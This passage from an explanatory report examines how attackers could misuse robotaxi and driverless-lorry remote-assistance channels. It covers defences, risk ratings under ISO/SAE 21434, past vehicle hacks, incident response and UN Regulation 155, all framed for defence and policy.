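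An attacker could record a genuine command from an operator and replay it when it is no longer correct. If an operator tells a car that a traffic light is green, the message is correct for a few seconds. Replaying it a minute later could make the car run a red light.

False images are harder to catch because the operator does nothing wrong. Suppose an attacker replaces the live video with a picture of an empty road. The operator looks carefully, sees nobody and tells the car to proceed. The company's log would record that the operator approved a dangerous manoeuvre, and the operator might be blamed. Investigators would need both the images that the car recorded and those that the operator saw to tell the attack from a mistake.

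Blocking the link between a vehicle and its remote operator does the least harm if the vehicle can reach a safe place by itself, and is more dangerous while the operator is guiding a manoeuvre.

An attacker can also cut vehicles off from help by keeping the operators busy. In the earlier example of 3,000 cars that each ask for help every 30 minutes, 70 agents receive about 98 requests a minute and can answer 140. Another 42 false requests a minute would use up their spare capacity and make real requests start to queue. The San Francisco blackout had a similar effect without an attacker.

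An intruder with stolen credentials can do only what the account permits. At Waymo and Tesla, software assigns the requests, so an intruder with an ordinary login could not target a particular car and would have to wait for a request and answer it wrongly. At 30 seconds per answer, one account could still give wrong answers to about 120 cars in an hour, although a run of strange answers might expose the intruder.

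Zhang and colleagues consider attackers from lone hackers to organised criminals, extremists and hostile states, and note that any of them may be an insider, such as a disgruntled employee. An insider already has a working account and knows what a normal session looks like, so the company may find it harder to tell sabotage from poor judgment, particularly if the insider gives only one wrong answer.

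A compromised supplier could do the most widespread damage. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that in 2025, four-legged robots made by Unitree were found to contain a service called CloudSail that kept them permanently connected to the manufacturer's servers. This connection could have let someone access the robots without the operator's knowledge. Robotaxi companies also buy parts and software from suppliers. If a modem or a remote-support program had a similar hidden connection, every car or workstation that used it would share the weakness.

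### Rating one scenario under ISO/SAE 21434

To decide which of these attacks to deal with first, engineers can use threat analysis and risk assessment, a method set out in ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for road vehicle cybersecurity. Tesla told Markey that its security framework is certified to this standard.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) outlines the method. Engineers identify what needs protection, the harm an attack could cause, and the actions that could lead to that harm. They then trace the possible attack paths. The example below uses the question about the school bus, and its ratings are invented.

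The asset is the integrity of the agent's answer, meaning that the car should receive only what an authorised agent sent. In the damage scenario, the car passes the bus and hits a child crossing the road. In the threat scenario, an intruder with a stolen account answers "No" while the bus's signals are active. The attack path requires the intruder to obtain the login, get into the company's system, receive a request about a school bus and answer it before anyone notices.

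The next step is to rate the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists four kinds of impact: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The death of a child, for example, is a severe safety impact.

Engineers then rate the attack's feasibility on five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the system and equipment it requires, and the window of opportunity. This intruder may not need rare skills or equipment once they have the login, but they need to know how the company's tools work. The window of opportunity is also narrow, because the intruder cannot choose when a car will meet a school bus. A medium rating seems reasonable.

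The risk level combines the two ratings. A severe impact with high feasibility gets the maximum of 5, and the level falls as either rating falls. For the ratings used here, the rule is

risk = 5 − i − f

where i is the number of steps the impact is below severe and f is the number of steps the feasibility is below high. The impact is severe, so i is 0. Medium is one step below high, so f is 1 and the risk level is 4.

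The company must now choose whether to avoid the risk by removing the feature, reduce it, share it through insurance or a contract, or accept it. Stronger login checks might reduce the attack's feasibility to low, which would bring the risk down to 3. Alternatively, the company could program the car to stay behind a school bus until the car's own sensors also indicate that the bus's signals are off. A false "No" alone would then not make the car pass the bus. The worst remaining outcome might be that the car waits too long and blocks the road. This is a moderate impact, so the risk would fall to 2 even if the intruder could still get in.

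The exact risk scores are open to some doubt. If another team rated the original attack as highly feasible, its risk would be 5 instead of 4. *A Physics-Based Context-Aware Approach for Anomaly Detection in Teleoperated Driving Operations* (Ghosh, Zaboli and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that its analysis of impact was subjective. Severe is also the highest impact rating, so an attack that could kill one person may get the same score as one that could kill a hundred. A fleet operator therefore needs to record both the risk level of each attack and the number of vehicles it could reach.

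### The Volpe study of driverless lorries

The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center applied the same standard to a whole system for helping driverless lorries. When a lorry cannot find its way past an obstacle, a remote person sends it waypoints, but the ADS still does the driving. The Center's summary, *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026), reports more than 90 threat scenarios and 24 possible mitigations.

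The analysts defined the system's functions and boundaries, then looked for realistic attacks. They found physical and remote routes into both the control centre and the lorries. Their mitigations cover communications, access controls, operators' workstations and ways to keep the command channel working when something goes wrong. There are nearly four attack scenarios for every mitigation, so many mitigations presumably address several threats.

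Volpe's 90 scenarios describe a notional system, which the team built from research and discussions with government experts and developers, not vulnerabilities found in a real lorry. The total depends partly on how finely the team divided the threats. One analyst might count a stolen password as one scenario, while another counts it separately for each command the thief could send. The number shows how much there is to check even when the remote person cannot steer, but it is not evidence of whether any particular lorries, such as Aurora's, are secure.

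Volpe delivered a final draft of the full report to the department's Intelligent Transportation Systems Joint Program Office in January 2025, but the department does not appear to have published it. The summary omits the risk rating of each scenario and the list of mitigations, so outsiders cannot see which threats the team considered most serious. The department has good reason to keep detailed attack paths private, but it could still release the ratings and mitigations. Smaller companies would probably benefit most, since they may not have the staff to repeat the work.

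### How the operator's authority changes the worst outcome

Stuttard and colleagues expect remote driving, monitoring and assistance to have similar vulnerabilities but to differ in how severe the consequences of an attack would be. A stolen password might give an attacker access to any of these systems, but what the attacker could do depends on what the vehicle lets an operator do.

Ghosh and colleagues describe how each type of control divides the work between the vehicle and the operator's station. In direct control, the vehicle senses its surroundings and moves the steering and brakes, but the station does almost everything between those two steps. The vehicle does more with waypoint guidance, and more still if the operator only corrects its perception.

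| Operator's authority | Worst plausible result of a false message | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no advice | The car crosses a red light or passes a school bus at normal speed | The ADS brakes for people and vehicles it detects |
| Waypoints | The car enters the oncoming lane or a closed road | The ADS can also refuse a path that its sensors show to be blocked |
| Low-speed control | The car hits a person, or moves into the path of faster traffic | A speed cap, if the car itself enforces it |
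| Full remote driving | A deliberate crash at road speed | Only protections on board that a remote driver cannot override |

Full remote driving is clearly the most dangerous of these, but the other three are harder to rank. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph lets an agent influence the car's movement more directly than a yes-or-no answer does. But the car may be unable to check a false answer about a red light, and that answer could put it in front of crossing traffic at 35 mph. Companies that allow only advice have ruled out the worst attacks, but they still have to protect the advice.

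A speed cap such as Tesla's 10 mph limit on direct control is much weaker protection if only the operator's workstation software enforces it, because an attacker who bypasses the workstation also bypasses the cap. Tesla says in its letter that the limit is enforced but does not specify where.

Ghosh and colleagues examine what could happen without such a limit. In their scenario, an attacker alters a remote driver's steering commands to a delivery vehicle as it turns at a junction. The vehicle leaves its intended path and may hit other traffic head-on or at an angle. They chose this attack because such collisions are among the deadliest. An attacker could cause one without controlling the vehicle for the whole trip.

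An attacker with slight influence over a thousand vehicles may do more damage than one with full control of a single vehicle. A command to stop is harmless when it reaches one car on an empty street, but it could block ambulances across a city if it reached every car in a fleet. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Taiwan's Central News Agency in September 2026 that hacking was the biggest risk with driverless vehicles, and that malware might force them to stop until someone fixed the problem. But she expects well-supported driverless vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. A fleet could prevent many ordinary crashes and still be exposed to a rare attack that affects all its cars at once.

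### What attackers have done so far

The best-known demonstration involved an ordinary car, a Jeep Cherokee, whose entertainment system researchers found a weakness in in 2015. Infosecurity Magazine recounts that they could control the steering, brakes and transmission from a laptop miles away, and that Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had no remote-driving function, but the researchers in effect created one from the flaw. A company's statement that its vehicles have no such function therefore does not prove that nobody can control them remotely, although an attacker has to break through more of the vehicle's defences when the function is absent.

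A real attack in 2010 needed less technical skill. *A Survey of Heavy Vehicle Cyber Security* (2026), from the American freight trade association NMFTA, lists it among hacking activities under the name of the suspect, Omar Ramos-Lopez. A car dealership in Austin had fitted vehicles with devices that let its staff disable them if buyers fell behind on payments. Police said that Ramos-Lopez, whom the dealership had laid off, used another employee's account to disable cars or set off their horns. The attack used functions the system was designed to provide and affected more than 100 drivers.

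The security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a comparable weakness in Subaru's connected-car service in November 2024. They took over an employee's account, which let them locate, unlock and remotely start customers' cars. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report. Neither of these two cases gave anyone control of a moving car, but both are closer than the Jeep case to an attack on remote assistance, because the intruders used a channel that the company had built for its own staff.

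Most studies of attacks on remote operation itself use models. Ghosh and colleagues inserted false steering values into recorded driving data rather than attacking a vehicle on the road. Zhang and colleagues ran a remote-operation system during a real drive, but they were demonstrating a way to protect its video. Volpe's lorry was hypothetical. These studies show which attacks are plausible, but they do not estimate how often those attacks would succeed against a company's actual defences.

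No attack on a robotaxi's remote-assistance channel appears to be publicly documented. The Wuhan stoppage looked like something an attack might cause, but it remains unexplained. The absence of known attacks is mildly reassuring, since driverless taxis have carried passengers for years and are a conspicuous target. But it may also reflect how few of these vehicles there were until recently, or how little the companies disclose. None of the seven companies mentioned an attack in its letter to Markey. He had asked about their security and any crashes involving remote assistance, so a company could answer his questions without mentioning an intruder it had caught before any harm occurred.

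## What limits the damage, and who acts when a vehicle is attacked?

To misuse remote assistance, an attacker has to get a false message to a car, and the car has to act on it. Some defences keep false messages out, and others limit the harm when one gets through. The companies' letters to Markey, the main public account of these defences, describe designs but give no test results. Waymo's outside audit in 2025 included cybersecurity, and Tesla has a certified security framework, but no company reported the results of any attempt to break in.

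### Keeping false messages out

Mutual authentication requires the car and the company's server to prove their identities to each other. Each holds a secret key and a certificate that links the key to its identity. Each side signs data generated for that connection, and the connection opens only if both signatures are valid. This prevents a stranger's computer from posing as an operations centre or flooding the agents with requests from cars that do not exist.

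Encryption keeps anyone on the mobile network from reading the messages, and the usual methods also reveal any alteration. It does not ensure that the content is true, so if malware on a car replaces the camera picture, encryption protects the false picture as it would a real one.

These measures identify machines, so a company also has to check who is using them. Waymo and Tesla require hardware-backed login, which means an operator needs a physical device as well as a password. Tesla operators must pass this check to start any connection to a car. It should stop a thief who has only a password, but it won't stop an insider, or malware on a workstation where an operator has already logged in.

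An attacker who cannot create a valid command may still try to replay an old one. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, although the company does not say how long a command lasts. A time limit alone does not stop every replay, because an attacker could resend a command after three seconds if it is valid for five. The car can prevent this by giving each exchange a serial number and accepting each number only once. It also needs a reliable clock, because if it takes the time from satellite signals, someone who falsifies those signals might make an old command look new.

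### Limiting what an intruder can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each account can do only what its owner's job requires. A Waymo agent's account opens only the tools the agent is certified to use, and agents cannot access the system that enforces this limit. Someone who steals a junior agent's login therefore cannot use the tool for moving a stopped car. Motional also separates duties, so no single role has every power.

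Zoox's cars communicate over a private wireless network that only authorised Zoox devices can access. May Mobility limits its agents' workstations to the programs they need and blocks general web browsing, which removes a common route for malware.

Tesla's operators can take direct control of a car only when it is stationary or nearly so. An intruder therefore could not seize a car moving along a fast road, but could wait for it to stop or have an accomplice stand in front of it to make it stop.

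Logs can show who sent a command, although they do not prevent an attack. UN Regulation 155, an international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, lists the deletion of event logs as a threat, so it is useful to keep a second copy. May Mobility adds its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log and separately records their screens, which gives investigators two records to compare.

| Defence | Who reports it | Attack it makes harder | What it does not stop |
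|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual authentication | May Mobility, Waymo | Posing as a car or an operations centre | Misuse of a genuine workstation |
| Encryption | All except Aurora, which gave no details | Reading or altering messages on the way | False images created on the car |
| Hardware-backed login | Tesla, Waymo | Using a stolen password | An insider |
| Expiring commands | May Mobility | Replaying an old answer | A new false answer |
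| Least privilege | Motional, Waymo | Using one account for everything | A false answer within the agent's normal work |
| Isolated wireless network | Zoox | Connecting with an unauthorised device | An authorised device that an attacker has compromised |
| Speed cap and standstill start | Tesla (10 mph), Waymo (2 mph) | Seizing a car at speed | A low-speed collision |
| Logging | All seven | Denying who sent a command | Harm done before anyone reads the log |

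### What the car will not refuse

If a false message gets past these defences, the car may still reject it. Waymo says it validates this behaviour in every software release. It should stop an attacker who draws a path that would take the car into a wall.

The car's checks offer much less protection against someone who knows what the car accepts than against an honest operator's mistakes. The car has a fair chance of catching some of those mistakes because they are not designed to pass its checks. An attacker with a stolen account can choose advice that will pass, such as the "No" that misled the car in Austin.

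A harmful command can also be valid. Tesla's operators can unlock a car's doors and change its destination, and a check for obstacles cannot detect an intruder using those commands to let in an accomplice or send a passenger to the wrong place.

Someone who controlled a shared server could do this on a larger scale by sending 200 cars to the street outside a hospital. Each car would have a clear, legal route, so its own checks would not reject the trip. The company would need a check on the whole fleet, such as a rule that no more than ten cars may go to one street without a supervisor's approval. That check would have to run on a system the attacker does not control.

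### Removing remote driving instead of guarding it

Interiano told Markey that Aurora's lorries do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither staff nor outsiders can drive one from a distance. May Mobility's agents also have no access to those controls.

Removing a function is safer than protecting it because the protections have to keep working for as long as the vehicle is in use. Suppose, for illustration, that the protections on remote steering have a 1% chance of failing in any year. The chance of at least one failure in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a lorry has no remote steering, an attacker with a stolen password cannot steer it remotely without first creating that function, as researchers did with a Jeep in 2015. That takes far more skill and access than logging in.

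Without direct control like Tesla's, a stuck vehicle may have to wait for a person to reach it. A city robotaxi company can keep a crew nearby, but a lorry on a remote motorway might be 60 miles from the nearest one, an hour's drive in good traffic. Other drivers have to avoid the lorry until the crew arrives. Removing remote driving therefore reduces the risk of a rare and possibly severe attack but makes ordinary breakdowns last longer. Waymo's 2 mph tool is a reasonable compromise because it can clear a traffic lane but is of little use for causing a deliberate crash.

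### What an operator might notice

Remote operators are not security specialists, but they may be the first to see that something is wrong.

A car works out its position partly from satellite signals, which a nearby transmitter can imitate. The operator's map might then show the car on a bridge while the car's cameras show the road underneath, or several cars in one district might appear to jump sideways at the same moment. The operator should not respond by drawing a new path, because a 20 m error in the car's position may shift the path by 20 m too. It is safer to have the car stop where its own sensors show a clear space and to tell the security team, who can check other cars in the area. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists false satellite messages as a threat and suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated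 sensor data.

Malware is harder to spot from an operator's desk. A car might restart repeatedly, ignore valid commands or log a command that nobody remembers sending, but ordinary faults can look similar. Operators often reboot when software malfunctions, but rebooting a car with malware could erase evidence from its memory and leave the malware in place. If operators suspect malware, they should keep the car stopped and let the security team decide whether to reboot.

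If people surround or enter a car, the operator can help more than a software specialist can. The operator can see whether anyone is threatening the passengers, speak to them if there is an audio link, and call the police. Motional's agents have no view or sound from the cabin, so somebody else would have to notice an intruder there. The security team should inspect the car before it carries passengers again, because UNECE lists USB and diagnostic ports among the ways into a vehicle's systems.

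### From the first warning to the return to service

Rudin and colleagues divide incident response into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards. None of the companies' letters explains how an operator who suspects an attack should alert the security team. The table shows one workable way to divide the tasks.

| Step | Remote operator | Security team |
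|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reports a scene or session that looks wrong | Monitors logins, network traffic and vehicle logs |
| Confirmation | Compares the cameras with the map | Checks the report through a separate channel |
| Isolation | Stops advising the vehicle | Blocks accounts, devices or servers |
| Safe stop | Can stop one vehicle that is in danger | Recommends whether to stop others |
| Recovery | Helps passengers and directs the field crew | Tells the crew how to preserve evidence |
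| Return to service | Waits for clearance | Confirms that the weakness is gone |

If strange answers start coming from an agent's account, the security team might detect the problem from the pattern of answers or from a login at an unusual hour. May Mobility works with a Vehicle Cybersecurity Operations Center that continuously monitors traffic between its vehicles and its remote assistance systems and responds to threats.

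The team then has to confirm the problem without relying on the system it suspects. It could phone the agent on a number already on file, because an intruder might answer a message sent to the workstation. It could also compare the car's log with the recording of the agent's screen. If the agent clicked "Yes" and the car received "No", something changed the answer on the way. If the agent clicked nothing, someone else probably used the account.

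The company should isolate as little of the system as the evidence allows. Blocking one account and moving its requests to other agents barely affects the service. If the fault is in a server that every agent uses, the company may have to disconnect it. Moving the work to another site, as Waymo and Zoox can, helps when a centre goes offline, but not if both sites use the same compromised login system.

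The company may need to stop only the cars that have acted on suspicious advice. A field crew can then collect them and preserve their data. *When Stopping Fails* found that, with many failed vehicles, first responders had to get remote help or disable the self-driving function by hand. If the company has disconnected remote help because of an attack, they can only disable it by hand. Police and firefighters therefore need a way to disable a car on the spot that does not depend on the operations centre.

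Before the cars carry passengers again, the company should replace any stolen keys, reinstall clean software and close the route that the attacker used. It can then start with a few cars in a small area, which limits the harm if the fault comes back. Apollo Go's return to Wuhan after the March stoppage has been gradual, although there is no evidence that an attack caused the stoppage. FintecDaily reported that in the summer, passengers in one outlying district could book rides while users in another waited a long time without getting a car. In mid-November, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), officials said that Apollo Go was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

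For the review after an attack, Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures of an operations centre's performance. They include the time to respond to a stopped vehicle, disruptions to emergency responders, and how long the fleet is out of service. These would show how much an attack disrupted the service, but none counts intrusions, so a quiet attack that stopped no cars could go unrecorded.

### When the rescue channel may be compromised

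Operators normally rescue a car over a remote connection. An attacker who controls that connection may block a genuine order to stop, or send a false one to every car. Refusing to stop is usually more dangerous than stopping, so there is little reason to design an automated driving system (ADS) to reject the order.

A false fleet-wide stop could have effects like those of the Wuhan stoppage. Some stranded passengers there called the police for help, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

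Germany requires a driverless car to stop safely if it detects unauthorised access to its radio link. This protects a single car, but an attacker who could trigger that detection in a thousand cars could stop them all without sending a stop command.

If a company suspects that only its operations centre has been compromised, it may be better to disconnect remote assistance and let the cars keep driving, which Zoox says its robotaxis can do. The cars could finish their trips and return to their depots, while field crews collected any that got stuck. Disconnecting is easier for a fleet that needs less remote help.

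Regulators can encourage designs that let cars cope by themselves when remote assistance fails. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that China issued its mandatory standard in August and that it will take effect on 1 July. The standard will require this ability if the final text kept a rule from the June draft. But letting cars drive on is much harder to justify if the malware may be on the cars.

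If a company suspects that its main channel is compromised, it needs another way to stop its vehicles. A passenger's stop button is one option, and it affects only one car. The company could also build a second radio link with its own keys, servers and staff. To limit misuse, this link should accept only an order to find a safe place and stop, not a path or a speed. The two links are independent only if an attacker cannot disable both through the same software on the car. The second link's keys could also be stolen, so they need at least as much protection as the main channel's.

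Another safeguard is to require two people to approve any order that affects the whole fleet, so that one stolen account or angry employee cannot stop every car. The two approvers need separate devices and should confirm the order by voice, because an intruder who controls the login system might forge both approvals. One person should be able to stop a single car, since a second approver might take a minute to answer while the car heads towards a fire scene.

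A company can also send a fleet-wide order in stages. With 3,000 cars on the road, an order to stop might go to 30 cars first, to another 300 after two minutes, and to the remaining 2,670 two minutes later. If staff discover after three minutes that the order is false, they can cancel it when only 330 cars have stopped.

When the order is genuine, the delay lets the last 2,670 cars drive for four extra minutes. At an average of 15 mph, each covers another mile, perhaps under an attacker's influence. The company could reduce this risk by first stopping the cars most likely to be affected. It could also let two senior staff skip the stages if cars are already behaving dangerously.

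These safeguards work best together. One operator should be able to stop a single car immediately, but stopping the whole fleet should require two people and normally happen in stages. The security team should have to approve any restart, because an attacker may want the cars moving again before anyone has inspected them.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 makes vehicle manufacturers responsible for much of this work. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cybersecurity that covers development, production and the years after production ends. The approval lasts at most three years before the authority must reassess the system.

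The manufacturer must continually monitor for attacks and weaknesses, including on vehicles already in use, and be able to detect them from the vehicles' data and logs. If a threat needs a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe". The vehicles must help to detect and prevent attacks, and provide data that lets investigators analyse attempted and successful ones.

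The manufacturer reports its findings, including any new attacks, to the authority at least once a year and confirms that its defences still work. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority can require improvements or withdraw the approval.

Several of the regulation's requirements apply to remote assistance, although the regulation does not name it. The manufacturer must assess how the vehicle interacts with outside systems. The list of threats includes insiders who abuse their access to company servers, attacks that disable those servers, and replayed messages. The required defences include limits on what each user can do and ways to recover after a server failure.

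The regulation is weaker on what happens during an attack. It sets no time limit beyond "reasonable", which could mean minutes for a hijacked fleet or months for a minor flaw. It also does not specify who may stop a fleet or how an operator should report a suspicious car. Its duties fall on the manufacturer, but a robotaxi company may buy its cars from another business and run the operations centre itself. The manufacturer must manage risks from its suppliers and service providers, but a customer that runs an operations centre does not clearly count as either.

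The United States has not joined the agreement behind the regulation, so American companies do not have to meet it for cars they use only in the United States. Where it applies, the annual reports go to the approval authority, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.
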